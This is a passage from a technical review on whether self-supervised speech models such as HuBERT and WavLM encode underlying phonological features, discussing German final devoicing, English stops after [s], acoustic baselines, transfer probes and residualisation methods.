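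Some apparent traces, however, come from the particular words being compared. In Mandarin, a third tone before another third tone changes to sound like a second tone. *Form and meaning co-determine the realization of tone in Taiwan Mandarin* (2024) reports that in conversational speech, the pitch curves of third-third and second-third sequences seemed to differ only when the statistical model left out which word, or which sense of a word, the speaker was using. When the model included this information, no evidence of incomplete neutralisation remained.

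English homophones show why this control is necessary. *Wait* and *weight* have the same underlying sounds, so a difference between them cannot be the trace of a neutralised feature. In *Letters hide the truth from our eyes*, Tseng, Ernestus and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on spectrograms of 14,000 recordings of 35 such pairs from American television news. A spectrogram shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. The classifier distinguished the words in every pair better than chance. Its accuracy averaged 62.5% without information about duration and 58.1% with duration alone.

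Tseng and colleagues attribute the differences largely to meaning, which a linear mapping could partly relate to the details of pronunciation. Neighbouring words may also contribute. For example, *wait* often comes before *for*, and the start of the [f] could affect the end of the vowel or the [t]. The researchers checked whether pauses before or after the words explained the accuracy, but that does not rule out an effect of neighbouring words.

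Either way, 62.5% on *Rad* and *Rat* would not be enough to show a trace of voicing. It would be better to train a classifier on several pairs that differ in underlying voicing and test it on other such pairs. A general lengthening of vowels before voiced consonants should carry over to the new pairs, while differences peculiar to individual words should not.

### How the vocabulary changes the effect of a trace

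The same acoustic difference affects listeners more in some words than in others. Kleber and colleagues played invented town names, such as *Niedlinn* and *Nietlinn*, to nineteen Germans. In a series of seven versions, they gradually shortened the vowel before the stop and lengthened the closure by the same amount, moving the name from *Niedlinn* towards *Nietlinn*. The share of "voiceless" answers rose by 22 percentage points over the series, but by only 10.5 points for *Widdlinn* and *Wittlinn*, which have a short vowel.

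Voiced stops are very rare after short vowels in German, and listeners seem to have taken this into account. They answered "voiceless" for 36.6% of the names with short vowels and 10.9% of those with long vowels. The comparison isn't perfect, because each step changed the long vowel of *Niedlinn* by 14 milliseconds but the short vowel of *Widdlinn* by only 7.

Frequency in the vocabulary also failed to explain one result. Listeners were more sensitive to the change with /g/ and /k/ than in *Niedlinn*, where they should have been most sensitive because German has many pairs with /d/ and /t/ after a long vowel. With /g/ and /k/, the share of "voiceless" answers rose by 33 points even after a short vowel. Kleber and colleagues suggest that listeners may have heard the stop as the start of the next syllable, where German does distinguish voicing. German syllables can begin with *gl* or *kl* but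 not with *dl* or *tl*.

A speech model trained on German could learn the same regularities. Its states might then reflect a small difference in vowel length strongly in some words and hardly at all in others, which would make an average over a mixed word list hard to interpret. Reporting results separately for each vowel and consonant would show whether this happens.

### What a speech model may be hearing

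A probe that separates isolated recordings of *Rad* and *Rat* may be using only vowel length. In a 200-millisecond vowel, a 10% difference is 20 milliseconds, or one frame in HuBERT. Smaller differences could also affect the hidden states, including those for the [t].

Synthetic speech might lack acoustic traces of a neutralised voicing contrast. *German Word-Final Devoicing in Naturally-Produced and TTS Speech* (Block, Predeck and Zellou, 2022) compared two German speakers with one Apple and one Amazon voice on invented words such as *pab* and *pap*. The human speakers' vowels averaged 164 milliseconds before voiced consonants and 85 before voiceless ones, while the synthetic voices' vowels averaged 87 and 85. Vocal fold vibration continued into many of the human speakers' final consonants but none of the synthetic ones.

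The human speakers' difference of 79 milliseconds is suspiciously large. It is about nine times the difference Röttger and colleagues found in their first experiment, and almost three times the difference they found in plurals, where voicing is not neutralised. Block and colleagues' two speakers read the invented words aloud, so they may well have followed the spelling.

Fifty-six German listeners identified the underlying consonant in 62% of the natural recordings and 49% of the synthetic ones. These averages include versions in which the researchers equalised the length and pitch of the vowels. In those versions, listeners' accuracy on the human speakers' voiced consonants fell to chance, so the vowel was evidently the main cue. Equalising the vowels made no difference for the synthetic voices.

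But the synthetic voices kept some traces, since closure length still differed between some voiced and voiceless consonants. They were also concatenative, meaning that the software joined pieces of recorded speech. A neural system that learns to turn spelling into sound might instead reproduce the trace in its training recordings, particularly if they come from people reading aloud.

### Making recordings without a trace

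One method is splicing, in which a researcher cuts a sound from one recording and inserts it into another. Giving *Rad* and *Rat* the same recorded [t] makes the final consonants identical but leaves the difference in the vowel. Replacing the vowel as well may not be enough, because a trace can begin with the first sound of the word. Kleber and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an initial [l] is longer in [liːd] than in [liːt]. Splicing also creates joins at which the pitch or tone of voice may jump. If only the recordings of *Rad* contain a join, a probe can learn to detect it, so both words need one.

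Resynthesis uses software to rebuild a recording with a chosen property changed, such as vowel length, but other cues can survive. Kleber and colleagues made their entire series from recordings of voiced stops. They shortened the vowel, lengthened the closure and filtered out the vibration during the closure, yet listeners still mostly answered "voiced" in the first experiment. Röttger and colleagues reversed the usual difference in vowel length in their plurals, and listeners still identified the stops correctly 99% of the time. Those stops stood between vowels, where German has much stronger cues to voicing, but the example shows that removing one cue can have little effect.

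A researcher can also ask a speaker to say the other word, such as *Rat* in a sentence about wheels. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) includes a similar substitution, with *mug* in place of *mud* in "In the intense heat, the mug cracked up completely". Saying *Rat* avoids any trace of the /d/ in *Rad*, but the recording then has the fine detail of a real /t/. If a model still treats the word as *Rad*, it does so despite the acoustic evidence. If it does not, the model may lack the underlying feature, or the detail of the /t/ may have outweighed it. The speaker might also pronounce the substituted word unusually carefully.

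The surest way to equalise the sound is to use one recording of [raːt] in both conditions and change only what comes before it. The recording then cannot carry information about which word the researcher intended. But the joins between the recording and its context need checking, and the hidden states for [raːt] may still contain information copied from the preceding context.

### The acoustic baseline

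No method reliably removes every acoustic trace, so a study also needs to measure how well the underlying feature can be predicted from the audio alone. Researchers usually train the same kind of probe on spectrograms of the same recordings, with the same train-test split, and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the model's hidden states.

No study seems to have done this for incomplete neutralisation in a speech model, but Tseng and colleagues offer a usable method. They divided each word, whatever its length, into 50 time steps and measured the energy in 21 frequency bands at each step. This gave 1,050 numbers per word, which they compressed to 50 before training the classifier. They avoided hidden states from speech networks because these also contain information about surrounding words.

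If the network receives a whole sentence and the spectrogram covers only one word, the network has an advantage unrelated to underlying forms, so both should cover the same stretch of audio. The baseline should also include the word's duration and the speaking rate, because stretching every word to the same number of time steps hides some of the timing.

If the spectrogram probe scores 62% and the hidden-state probe scores 63%, the acoustic trace is enough to explain the hidden-state result. A hidden-state score of 80% would be harder to interpret. The network might have added knowledge of the word or its context, or it might have turned the same trace into a form that a linear probe can detect more easily. Training a more flexible classifier on the spectrogram helps test the second possibility, although a low score would not rule it out.

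Research on word stress shows how a model could beat the acoustic baseline without representing the feature being tested. *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (2025) compared how well acoustic measurements, the output of a model's convolutional layers and its later layers predicted stress in five languages. The convolutional output did about as well as the acoustic measurements. In Polish and Hungarian, the acoustic measurements were less reliable, but the later layers still predicted stress with high accuracy. The test words had two syllables, and in both languages stress in such words normally falls on the first. A probe could therefore succeed just by telling first syllables from second ones.

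An untrained network is another useful comparison. Martin and colleagues tested HuBERT alongside a version with random weights and one trained on sounds other than speech. The random version has the same layers and mixes information across frames in the同 way, but it has learned nothing about any language. If a probe separates *Rad* from *Rat* equally well in the random and trained versions, the result is no evidence that training taught the model an underlying /d/.

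## Reading the underlying category of a stop from hidden layers

Martin and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of HuBERT to test whether the network groups sounds by phoneme or only by how they sound. They used English stops because the two groupings differ there. At the start of a word, English /p/ is aspirated (followed by a puff of breath), so *peak* starts with [pʰ]. After [s] it is unaspirated, so *speak* has a plain [p]. The /b/ of *beak* is also unaspirated, and many speakers don't vibrate their vocal folds while their lips are closed, so it sounds much like [p].

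English stops after [s] closely resemble initial /b, d, g/. In *English Stops After Initial /s/*, Davidsen-Nielsen measured how long the stop's release lasted, including any aspiration, in 216 recorded words. The average was 80 milliseconds for initial /p, t, k/, 30 for initial /b, d, g/ and 20 for stops after [s]. He then cut the [s] off words like *spear* and *scold* and played the rest to 32 listeners, who heard /b/, /d/ or /g/ 92% of the time.

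| | *peak* | *speak* | *beak* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface form of the stop | [pʰ] | [p] | [p] |
| Phonemic grouping | /p/ | /p/ | /b/ |
| Phonetic grouping | aspirated | unaspirated | unaspirated |

Martin and colleagues trained one probe on each grouping, and did the same for /t/ and /d/ and for /k/ and /g/. The recordings came from a database of one speaker saying 26,793 English words and 9,592 invented ones, each in isolation.

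A probe could pass the phonemic test by checking for a preceding [s], since any labial stop after [s] counts as /p/. To prevent this, the researchers added a third class of other consonants between an initial [s] and a vowel, such as the [k] of *ski* and the [l] of *sleep*. The probe had to assign every sound to one of the three classes, so a preceding [s] was no longer enough to identify /p/.

The test used the speech-trained, non-speech and random versions of HuBERT, with a log-mel spectrogram of 80 frequency bands as the acoustic baseline.

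### Scores at the ceiling

In all three networks, both probes' scores rose from near chance to high within the first few convolutional layers, then dipped at the end of the convolutional stage. In the transformer layers, the scores were nearly perfect for both trained networks and far lower, though still above chance, for the random one.

Scores this high leave no room for differences between the groupings, so the researchers made the task harder by keeping only part of each hidden state. They used principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They needed to keep enough components for a probe to detect obvious properties of the sound, but not so many that it could pick up information about the whole word.

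They chose the number with four control tests that did not involve aspiration. Two were tests a phonological representation should pass: telling consonants from vowels, and stressed vowels from unstressed ones. The other two were tests it should fail: telling from a vowel's hidden state whether the sound four places earlier, or four places later, was a consonant or a vowel. If P₁ and P₂ are the scores on the first pair and N₁ and N₂ those on the second, the best number of components *d* is the one that maximises

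S(*d*) = sum over all layers of (P₁ + P₂ − N₁ − N₂)

They tried powers of two for the number of dimensions to keep, and settled on 16 for the speech-trained and random networks and 8 for the network trained on other audio. The log-mel baseline kept all 80 of its dimensions, which makes it hard to compare directly with the reduced networks.

With 16 components, speech-trained HuBERT did better than the other two networks. In its late convolutional and early transformer layers, the phonemic probe also outperformed the phonetic one. The phonetic probe did relatively better in later layers. Martin and colleagues attribute this to the training task, because fine phonetic detail helps to predict a masked 20-millisecond frame.

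The random network and the one trained on other audio also did better on the phonemic grouping than on the phonetic one. Neither had learned anything about English, so an advantage for the phonemic grouping is not by itself evidence that a network has learned English phonemes.

### A cue in the pitch

Martin and colleagues had expected the opposite from these two networks because *speak* and *beak* are acoustically similar. They suggest that their only speaker may have timed the two stops differently, in which case the "unaspirated" class would combine two dissimilar sounds.

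Another possibility does not depend on the speaker being unusual. According to Kirby (2018), in *Onset pitch perturbations and the cross-linguistic implementation of voicing*, the pitch at the start of a vowel in languages like English is generally higher after phonologically voiceless stops, whatever their other phonetic properties. Differences of at least 20 hertz often last for up to 100 milliseconds, or five HuBERT frames. For this effect he cites, among other works, a 2015 article by Dmitrieva and colleagues, on which Martin and colleagues based their expectation that *speak* would pattern with *beak*.

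Earlier measurements support this. Monpeán González (2006), in *The phonological status of English oral stops after tautosyllabic /s/*, reports that Ohde and Wingate found nearly identical pitch curves after aspirated stops and after stops following [s], and significantly lower pitch after initial /b, d, g/. The stop in *speak* therefore resembles the one in *beak* in release time but the one in *peak* in pitch. Martin and colleagues call the grouping with *peak* phonemic, and a network could learn it from the audio alone.

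The probes used only the frames of the stop, so the pitch of the following vowel could reach them only if the transformer mixed in information from later frames, or if the last frame included the edge of the vowel. It is unclear whether a random network preserves pitch well enough for this. Resynthesising the recordings with the same pitch after every stop and retraining the probes would show whether they rely on pitch.

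Another test is whether a network learns the phonetic grouping of stops before the phonemic one. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, probed HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 at successive points in training for five properties, ranging from absolute pitch to phoneme identity. The models learned properties closer to the acoustic surface earlier. If the phonemic grouping is the more abstract one, it should likewise emerge after the phonetic grouping.

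### How a probe can combine surface facts

The third class of sounds prevents a probe from relying on [s] alone, but not from using [s] together with other facts. Suppose the hidden states record three things about a consonant, each as 0 or 1: whether it is aspirated (A), whether it follows [s] (S), and whether it is a labial stop (L). None of them is an underlying feature. A linear probe can give each class a score and choose the highest:

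- /p/: A + S − 0.5
- /b/: 0
- third class: 2 − 3L

| Stop in | A | S | L | Score for /p/ | Score for /b/ | Score for third class | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *peak* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | /p/ |
| *speak* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | /p/ |
| *beak* | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | /b/ |
| *ski* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | third class |

The probe gets every answer right by learning the disjunction "aspirated or after [s]", and nothing in the hidden states represents what *peak* and *speak* are supposed to share. Changing the score for /p/ to A − 0.5 gives the phonetic grouping from the same hidden states. Near-perfect scores on both groupings therefore show only that the network keeps the sounds apart, since the information about which sounds belong together comes from the labels.

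Martin and colleagues conclude that HuBERT has phonemic representations, but they also say that the lack of a marked difference between the two groupings suggests remaining confounds.

### Is there a /p/ in *speak*?

A more basic problem than the probe is that it is debatable whether *speak* contains a /p/ at all. The /d/ of German *Rad* is audible in the plural, but no related form of *speak* reveals the category of its stop, and no English word *sbeak* contrasts with it. Phonologists have variously called the stop a /p/, a /b/ or a member of a third category, as Monpeán González reviews. The best-known third-category analysis treats it as an "archiphoneme" /P/, which has everything /p/ and /b/ share but no value for voicing.

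The spelling and the pitch of the vowel both favour /p/. Ordinary speakers also rate *spill* as more similar to *pill* than to *bill*, though anyone who can read has been taught to write it with a *p*. Children who have not yet learned the conventional spelling sometimes write "sbek" for *speak*. Stemberger examined 31 slips of the tongue in which a speaker dropped the [s], as in "who tole the spoon?", and found a voiceless stop in 28 and a voiced one in three. But he pointed out that voiceless stops are more common in English anyway, so an archiphoneme might usually turn into one. Monpeán González's own experiment, in which English speakers learned to sort words by their sounds, supported /p/.

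The label /p/ for the stop in *speak* is the analyst's choice. The network cannot have learned it in the way it might learn that *Rad* has a /d/, because the recordings would be the same if the analyst had chosen /b/. Once the context shows that a labial stop follows [s] within a word, the label is certain, so the information bound allows a probe to score perfectly from context alone, even if the stop were inaudible.

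Human listeners also use the [s]. Monpeán González describes an experiment by Sawusch and Jusczyk in which people heard a syllable as /ba/, but heard its stop as /p/ when the experimenters put the noise of an [s] before it. A network that did the same would resemble human listeners in this respect, but we still would not know whether the network or the listeners had stored a /p/.

### The transfer probe

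A transfer probe is a stricter design, trained only where the contrast is audible and tested only where it is neutralised. In German, the training set could consist of plurals like *Räder* and *Räte*, and the test set of uninflected forms like *Hund* 'dog' and *bunt* 'colourful', which end in underlying /d/ and /t/. The two sets should use different words, because otherwise the probe might classify *Rad* correctly only because it resembles *Räder*.

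A probe trained only on plurals cannot learn a separate cue for each context, because it gets labels from only one. It also more closely tests phonologists' claim that *Rad* and *Räder* contain the same /d/. If the network represents that /d/ the same way in both words, what the probe learns from plurals should apply to singulars.

A transfer probe can fail even when the hidden state contains the underlying feature. Suppose that a hidden state contains a number V for audible voicing, which is 2 for a voiced sound and −2 for a voiceless one, and a number U for underlying voicing, which is 1 or −1. V and U always have the same sign in the plurals, so the training data can't show which one the probe should use. A standard linear probe, trained with a penalty on large weights, will weight each number in proportion to its size, giving the score 2V + U. The probe classifies the stop as /d/ if the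 score is above zero.

| Consonant | V | U | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| /d/ in a plural | 2 | 1 | 5 | /d/ |
| /t/ in a plural | −2 | −1 | −5 | /t/ |
| /d/ at the end of a singular | −2 | 1 | −3 | /t/ |
| /t/ at the end of a singular | −2 | −1 | −5 | /t/ |

The probe classifies every final consonant as /t/, so its accuracy on singulars is 50% if underlying /t/ and /d/ are equally common. Yet the network represents the underlying voicing perfectly, and every final /d/ scores higher than every final /t/. A measure that compares ranks, such as the one Martin and colleagues used, would give 1.0 here. In a network with no U, the scores would be equal and the measure would give 0.5. Reporting ranks, or resetting the threshold on a separate set of singulars, is therefore better than reporting this accuracy.

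Even with ranks, a final /d/ will outrank a final /t/ in only about 64% of pairs if other properties of the words add random variation with a standard deviation of 4 to each score. The network might also represent underlying voicing along one direction between vowels and along another at the end of a word. A transfer probe would then perform at chance even though a probe trained on singulars did well. That would be evidence against a single shared /d/, but not against the network having the information in some form.

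A probe trained on German plurals could transfer to singulars by using vowel length, even if the model kept no underlying feature. Vowels are longer before voiced stops in plurals and slightly longer before devoiced stops in singulars. The acoustic baseline should therefore be trained on the same plurals and tested on the same singulars.

Martin and colleagues trained on both contexts together, but their recordings would allow a transfer test, with a probe trained on *peak* and *beak* and tested on *speak*. If the probe relies on aspiration, it should classify the stop as /b/, as Davidsen-Nielsen's listeners did when the [s] was missing. A /p/ classification would be harder to interpret, because it could result from the pitch or from the preceding [s] shifting the hidden states towards /p/. The test set has no underlying /b/ after [s] for comparison.

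Pairs of similar phrases can provide a test. Davidsen-Nielsen played people "Thanks, Stan, that'll be all", which sounds very similar to "Thanks, Dan, that'll be all", and 42% of the answers were "Dan". The stop follows an [s] in both sentences, but only the one in "Dan" is undisputedly /d/. If the network tracks the phoneme, a probe trained on *tan* and *Dan* should classify the two stops differently, and the acoustic baseline would show how much of that difference was audible.

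The same design applies when the sound is dropped entirely. Speakers of African American English often drop the last stop of a cluster, so that *guest* sounds like *guess*. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) tested wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, a model trained on transcribed speech, on 6,760 examples of these clusters. Probes typically told reduced clusters from fully pronounced ones with 70–80% accuracy, and the consonant before the missing stop contained cues to it. The paper concludes that the models do not treat reduction as complete deletion. But these probes detect whether the speaker pronounced the stop, which is a fact about the surface form. To test for an underlying /t/, one would train a probe to tell full pronunciations of words like *guest* from words like *guess*, then test it on reduced pronunciations of the *guest* words.

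### Arithmetic with phonological features

A transfer probe assumes that one direction in the hidden states can stand for voicing in many different sounds. There is good evidence that such directions exist. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, averaged hidden states over each phone and asked whether the difference between [d] and [t] would turn [p] into [b]:

[b] ≈ [p] + ([d] − [t])

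The test used 236 sets of four phones from recordings of English, covering consonants and vowels. In each set, the first phone differs from the second by the same features as the third differs from the fourth. A set passed if the calculated vector was more similar to real examples of the target phone than a randomly chosen different phone was, though less similar than two examples of the target are to each other. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

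| Representation | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| HuBERT, last layer | 94% |
| WavLM, last layer | 92% |
| wav2vec 2.0, middle layer | 61% |
| MFCC | 19% |
| Mel spectrogram | 0% |

MFCCs are a compact description of the shape of the sound spectrum. The models were trained only on English, but the arithmetic often worked for other languages too. The test used 468 sets from recordings of 95 languages, and 68% of the sets included a phone that English lacks. WavLM passed on 93% of all 468 sets, while HuBERT's pass rate dropped to 45%.

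The test is easier to pass than it sounds because the random phone will often be a vowel or a quite different consonant. Even with nothing added to it, [p] would probably be closer to [b] than such a phone is. Choi and colleagues also checked whether [b] − [p] resembles [d] − [t] more than mismatched differences resemble each other. The speech models again did better than the acoustic descriptions, although the models' scores usually peaked in the middle layers rather than the last.

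The baseline also depended heavily on whether the researchers cut the audio before or after processing it. The 19% for MFCCs comes from processing the whole utterance and then selecting the frames of the phone. When they cut out the phone first, the figure rose to 67%, probably because this changed how the software normalises loudness. The higher baseline reduces HuBERT's lead from 75 percentage points to 27. Cutting first made the speech models' results worse, which suggests that they rely on the surrounding sounds.

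### From a vector back to sound

In the more telling experiment, Choi and colleagues turned hidden states back into audio. They trained a vocoder, a network that generates a waveform, to reconstruct speech from WavLM's last layer. They computed a voicing vector by subtracting the average voiceless consonant from the average voiced one. Then they multiplied this vector by a number λ between −5 and 5, added it to the frames of a single consonant, and measured the resulting audio.

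The researchers measured voicing by the spectrum's centre of gravity, which is lower when the vocal folds vibrate. It fell smoothly as λ increased. In one example with [b], a positive λ made the vocal folds start vibrating earlier, during the closure if λ was large, and a negative λ made them start later. Vectors for nasality, lip rounding and five other features also changed the matching acoustic measurements in the expected direction. MFCC vectors had almost no effect on these measurements, even when the researchers cut the audio in the way that favoured MFCCs.

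This precision is a reason for caution when a sound is neutralised. A direction that tracks how much voicing a consonant has will place the final [t] of *Rad* at the voiceless end, next to the [t] of *Rat*. If *Rad* comes out slightly more voiced, the obvious explanation is the small acoustic trace that German speakers leave in such words. A graded scale cannot distinguish a sound with a little voicing from a voiceless sound that the network links to /d/. Distinguishing them would require using the same recording of [raːt] in both conditions.

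Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their results make it hard to decide whether the vectors represent a phonological class or just "a consistent phonetic difference". Their labels came from phonetic transcriptions, which record what speakers pronounced, so the method was likely to find vectors for surface features.

Impaired speech offers some further evidence that the directions follow the sound. In dysarthria, weak or poorly coordinated muscles make speech unclear, although the speaker may be aiming at the usual phonemes. *Training-Free Cross-Lingual Dysarthria Severity Assessment via Phonological Subspace Analysis* (2026) reports that the phonological structure of HuBERT's last layer blurs as the condition gets more severe. If the layer represented the intended phonemes, this structure should blur less. But HuBERT learned from healthy speakers, and unfamiliar audio might blur even an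 abstract representation.

A model could still have a second direction for underlying voicing, alongside the one for audible voicing. A study looking for it in German stops should compute the ordinary voicing vector from stops alone. Choi and colleagues' voicing vector overlaps with their vectors for nasals and for sonorants in general, since nearly all of these sounds are voiced. The study should also use several pairs of phones, because vectors based on a single pair, such as [b] and [p], had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the vector from the full data. A few hundred examples of varied consonants brought the similarity close to 1.

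The next step would be to subtract the average hidden-layer vector for the final [t] in words like *Rat* from the average for words like *Rad*, and compare the difference with the ordinary voicing vector. If both vectors point the same way, the network may represent the final consonant of *Rad* as partly voiced, or it may be detecting an acoustic trace of the underlying /d/. If the vectors are unrelated but the difference still separates new words reliably, the network distinguishes the two groups in some other way, perhaps from the neighbouring sounds.

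## Ruling out neighbouring sounds and known words

A probe may distinguish *Rad* from *Rat* by the neighbouring sounds, or because the network recognises the word, even if the network stores no /d/. The third class of sounds in the aspiration study ruled out one such cue, the preceding [s], but not neighbouring sounds in general.

### Features of the previous and next sounds

In March 2026, Choi and colleagues examined how a single frame represents several phones at once. They used the larger versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, and took the hidden state *h* from the middle frame of each phone. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) also supports using middle frames, because phonetic arithmetic works more reliably on them than on averages over the whole phone.

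The voicing vector for the current phone is a difference between two averages:

v⁰ = average of *h* where the current phone is voiced − average of *h* where it is voiceless

The vector for the previous phone uses frames from the same place, the middle of the current phone, but sorts them by what came before:

v⁻¹ = average of *h* where the previous phone is voiced − average of *h* where it is voiceless

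Choi and colleagues computed such vectors for four consonant features and four vowel features, at every position from two phones back to two phones ahead. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, and VoxAngeles, a collection of single words from 95 languages that were not in the models' training data.

In WavLM's last layer, vectors for different positions were nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity was close to zero), so a frame can separately record that the previous phone was voiced and that the current one is not. Low cosines alone would be unremarkable, because two random directions in the model's 1,024-dimensional hidden states typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. But the features also had similar relations to each other at every position, with high vowels opposite low ones and nasals close to voiced sounds. This pattern is better evidence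 that the network keeps a separate copy of the same feature system for each position.

How far this context extends depends on the measure. In WavLM, phonetic arithmetic for a given phone usually worked on frames within that phone, less often on frames in adjacent phones, and hardly ever two phones away. With spectrograms and MFCCs, it worked only near the middle of the phone itself. The difference vectors were shorter two phones away but still had an orderly structure. Choi and colleagues think the arithmetic underestimates the context because a single frame mixes so much information. A control for neighbouring sounds should therefore cover at least two phones on each side.

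The copies also switch at phone boundaries. When a voiced phone follows a voiceless one, the evidence that the next phone is voiced falls while the evidence that the current phone is voiced rises, and the two curves cross where TIMIT's annotators placed the boundary. Flaps are so short that a boundary error of one frame could make the vowel of *writer* look like the current phone.

### Finding out which sound a feature belongs to

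Choi and colleagues did not study neutralised sounds, but their vectors could help test whether a probe is detecting neighbouring sounds. If a probe separates the flaps of *writer* and *rider*, the researcher can compare the average difference between the two groups of flaps with the feature vectors for each position. If the difference points the same way as the previous-phone vector for low vowels, the probe is probably detecting the diphthong. The researcher can then remove the neighbours' directions from the hidden states and train a new probe. If the new probe fails, the flap's frames probably had no readable voicing feature of their own.

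The vowels in *Rad* and *Rat* differ slightly in length, which none of the eight features describes, so this pair needs an additional vector. That vector could come from long and short vowels in other words.

Difference vectors can be misleading when neighbouring sounds tend to agree. Let *x*₀ be 1 if the current consonant is voiced and −1 if it is voiceless, let *x*₋₁ be the same for the previous consonant, and suppose that

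*h* = *x*₀**a** + *x*₋₁**b**

where **a** and **b** are orthogonal directions of equal length. If voiced and voiceless consonants are equally common but neighbours agree in voicing 70% of the time, the formulas give v⁰ = 2**a** + 0.8**b** and v⁻¹ = 0.8**a** + 2**b**. These have a cosine of 0.69, although the network keeps the two positions perfectly separate. Removing v⁻¹ would then also remove part of the current consonant's voicing. The solution is to compute v⁻¹ once among voiced current consonants and once among voiceless ones, and average the two results, which gives 2**b**.

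A match with a neighbour's vector is more informative than a match with the current phone's, which could still come from an acoustic trace.

### Subtracting the phonemes

Removing the neighbours' features still leaves the possibility that the network recognises the whole word. Huo and Dunbar tested for this with residualisation, which subtracts from each hidden state the part that a known factor predicts. They applied it to the smaller versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, using audiobook recordings that contained 8,217 different words:

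1. They rescaled every dimension of the hidden states to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. They gave each frame a list *z* of 42 numbers, one for each phoneme or type of non-speech, with a 1 for the frame's own label and 0 everywhere else.
3. They fitted a ridge regression, which finds the weights *W* that predict *h* from *z* with the smallest squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. With labels of this kind, the prediction is roughly the average hidden state for that phoneme.
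4. They subtracted the prediction, leaving the residual *r* = *h* − *Wz*.
5. They trained new linear probes on the residuals, one to identify the phoneme and one to identify the word.

The phoneme probe shows whether the subtraction worked. Its accuracy in HuBERT was:

| Layer | Original | Residual | Residual without rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.46 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Transformer 1 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
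| Transformer 9 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Transformer 12 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.82 |

In layer 9, the subtraction removed most of the readable phoneme information but not all of it, since accuracy was still above the 0.116 that always guessing the most common phoneme would give. Much of the rest remained because Huo and Dunbar had left one-phoneme words out of the regression to avoid subtracting word information by accident. With those words included, accuracy fell below 0.16 in layers 1 to 10.

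In the convolutional layer, the subtraction made phonemes easier to identify. Huo and Dunbar suspect that, without rescaling, a probe can exploit differences in how each phoneme's hidden states are distributed. Another possible reason is that the amount subtracted depends on the label. Any error in that amount gives all frames with that label the same small shift, and if the frames barely vary in some direction, a probe can read the label from the shift. Residualisation can add the information it is meant to remove, so researchers need to run the phoneme probe again at every layer they use.

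Subtracting phonemes hardly changed how well the other probe identified words. Huo and Dunbar then subtracted triphones, sequences of three phonemes, which lowered word accuracy substantially in most layers. In HuBERT's layers 9 and 10 and wav2vec 2.0's layers 7 and 8, accuracy for words of three to six phonemes also dropped, but stayed well above the 50.3% expected from guessing the most common word for each triphone. These layers therefore encode word identity partly independently of the local sounds. Training did not guarantee this, because a masked stretch lasts only about three phonemes and HuBERT's targets come from individual frames.

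The network may therefore identify *Rad* as a word and link it to *Räder* or, after fine-tuning, to a spelling with *d*, without encoding any voicing feature on the [t]. Huo and Dunbar's results do not show what the network encodes about a word besides its identity.

Subtracting word identity too would remove any underlying voicing feature. Every recording of *Rad* has the same underlying /d/, and subtracting the average for each word removes everything its recordings have in common. The phoneme labels must describe the surface [t] in *Rad*. If they came from a pronunciation dictionary that lists the word with a /d/, subtracting by them would remove the voicing feature as well.

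### Held-out words and homophones

Testing a probe on words it was not trained on prevents it from succeeding by memorising a list. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) never uses the same word form to both train and test its part-of-speech classifier. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) goes further by keeping all forms of a word in the same set, so *bodies* cannot be in the test set if *body* is in the training set. A German study should hold out *Rad* together with *Räder*, and preferably also compounds such as *Fahrrad* 'bicycle'.

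If the network gave every word an arbitrary vector, a probe tested on held-out words would perform at chance. But words that sound alike may have similar vectors, and in Dutch the sounds at the end of a word predict its underlying voicing quite well. A probe that succeeds on held-out words should therefore also have to beat a predictor based on those sounds. The held-out words may also have been in the speech model's training data, even though they are new to the probe.

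Homophones are a more direct check on word knowledge. De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 831 hours of Dutch and tested them on 2,326 sets of three recordings, A, B and X. All three had the same phonetic transcription, but only A and X were the same word, as with the singular *brigade* and the plural *brigaden*. A model passed if its vector for A was more similar to its vector for X than to its vector for B. The German words *Lied* 'song' and *Lid* 'eyelid' are both pronounced [liːt] and both have an underlying /d/. If a model separates them as well as it separates *Rad* and *Rat*, the second result is not evidence of a voicing feature.

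De Heer Kloots and colleagues point out that words with the same transcription can still differ acoustically. Tseng and colleagues cannot rule out that spelling causes such differences, and suggest testing pairs with the same spelling, like the two meanings of *bank*. Spectrograms of the homophones would show how much of the separation was already in the audio.

### Invented words

A speech model can't recognise an invented word, but it can still infer a sound from the sounds around it. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) showed this with synthetic syllables in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*. They changed [l] gradually into [r] over eleven steps, numbered 0 to 10, and put each resulting sound after [t] or [s]. English words can begin with *tr* and *sl* but not with *tl* or *sr*. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for transcription began to favour *r* at step 4 after [t],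 but only at step 6 after [s].

The same ambiguous sound was thus more like [r] in one context than in the other, although none of the syllables was a word. The bias emerged around the fourth transformer layer. It was weaker in a version without fine-tuning, and absent from an untrained network and from one trained on non-speech audio. To rule out inference from neighbouring sounds, an invented word with underlying /d/ must be paired with one that has underlying /t/ and the same neighbouring sounds, like *Drud* and *Drut*.

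A recogniser may transcribe an invented word as a similar-sounding real word, so *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* uses both non-words and real words.

### Shuffled labels

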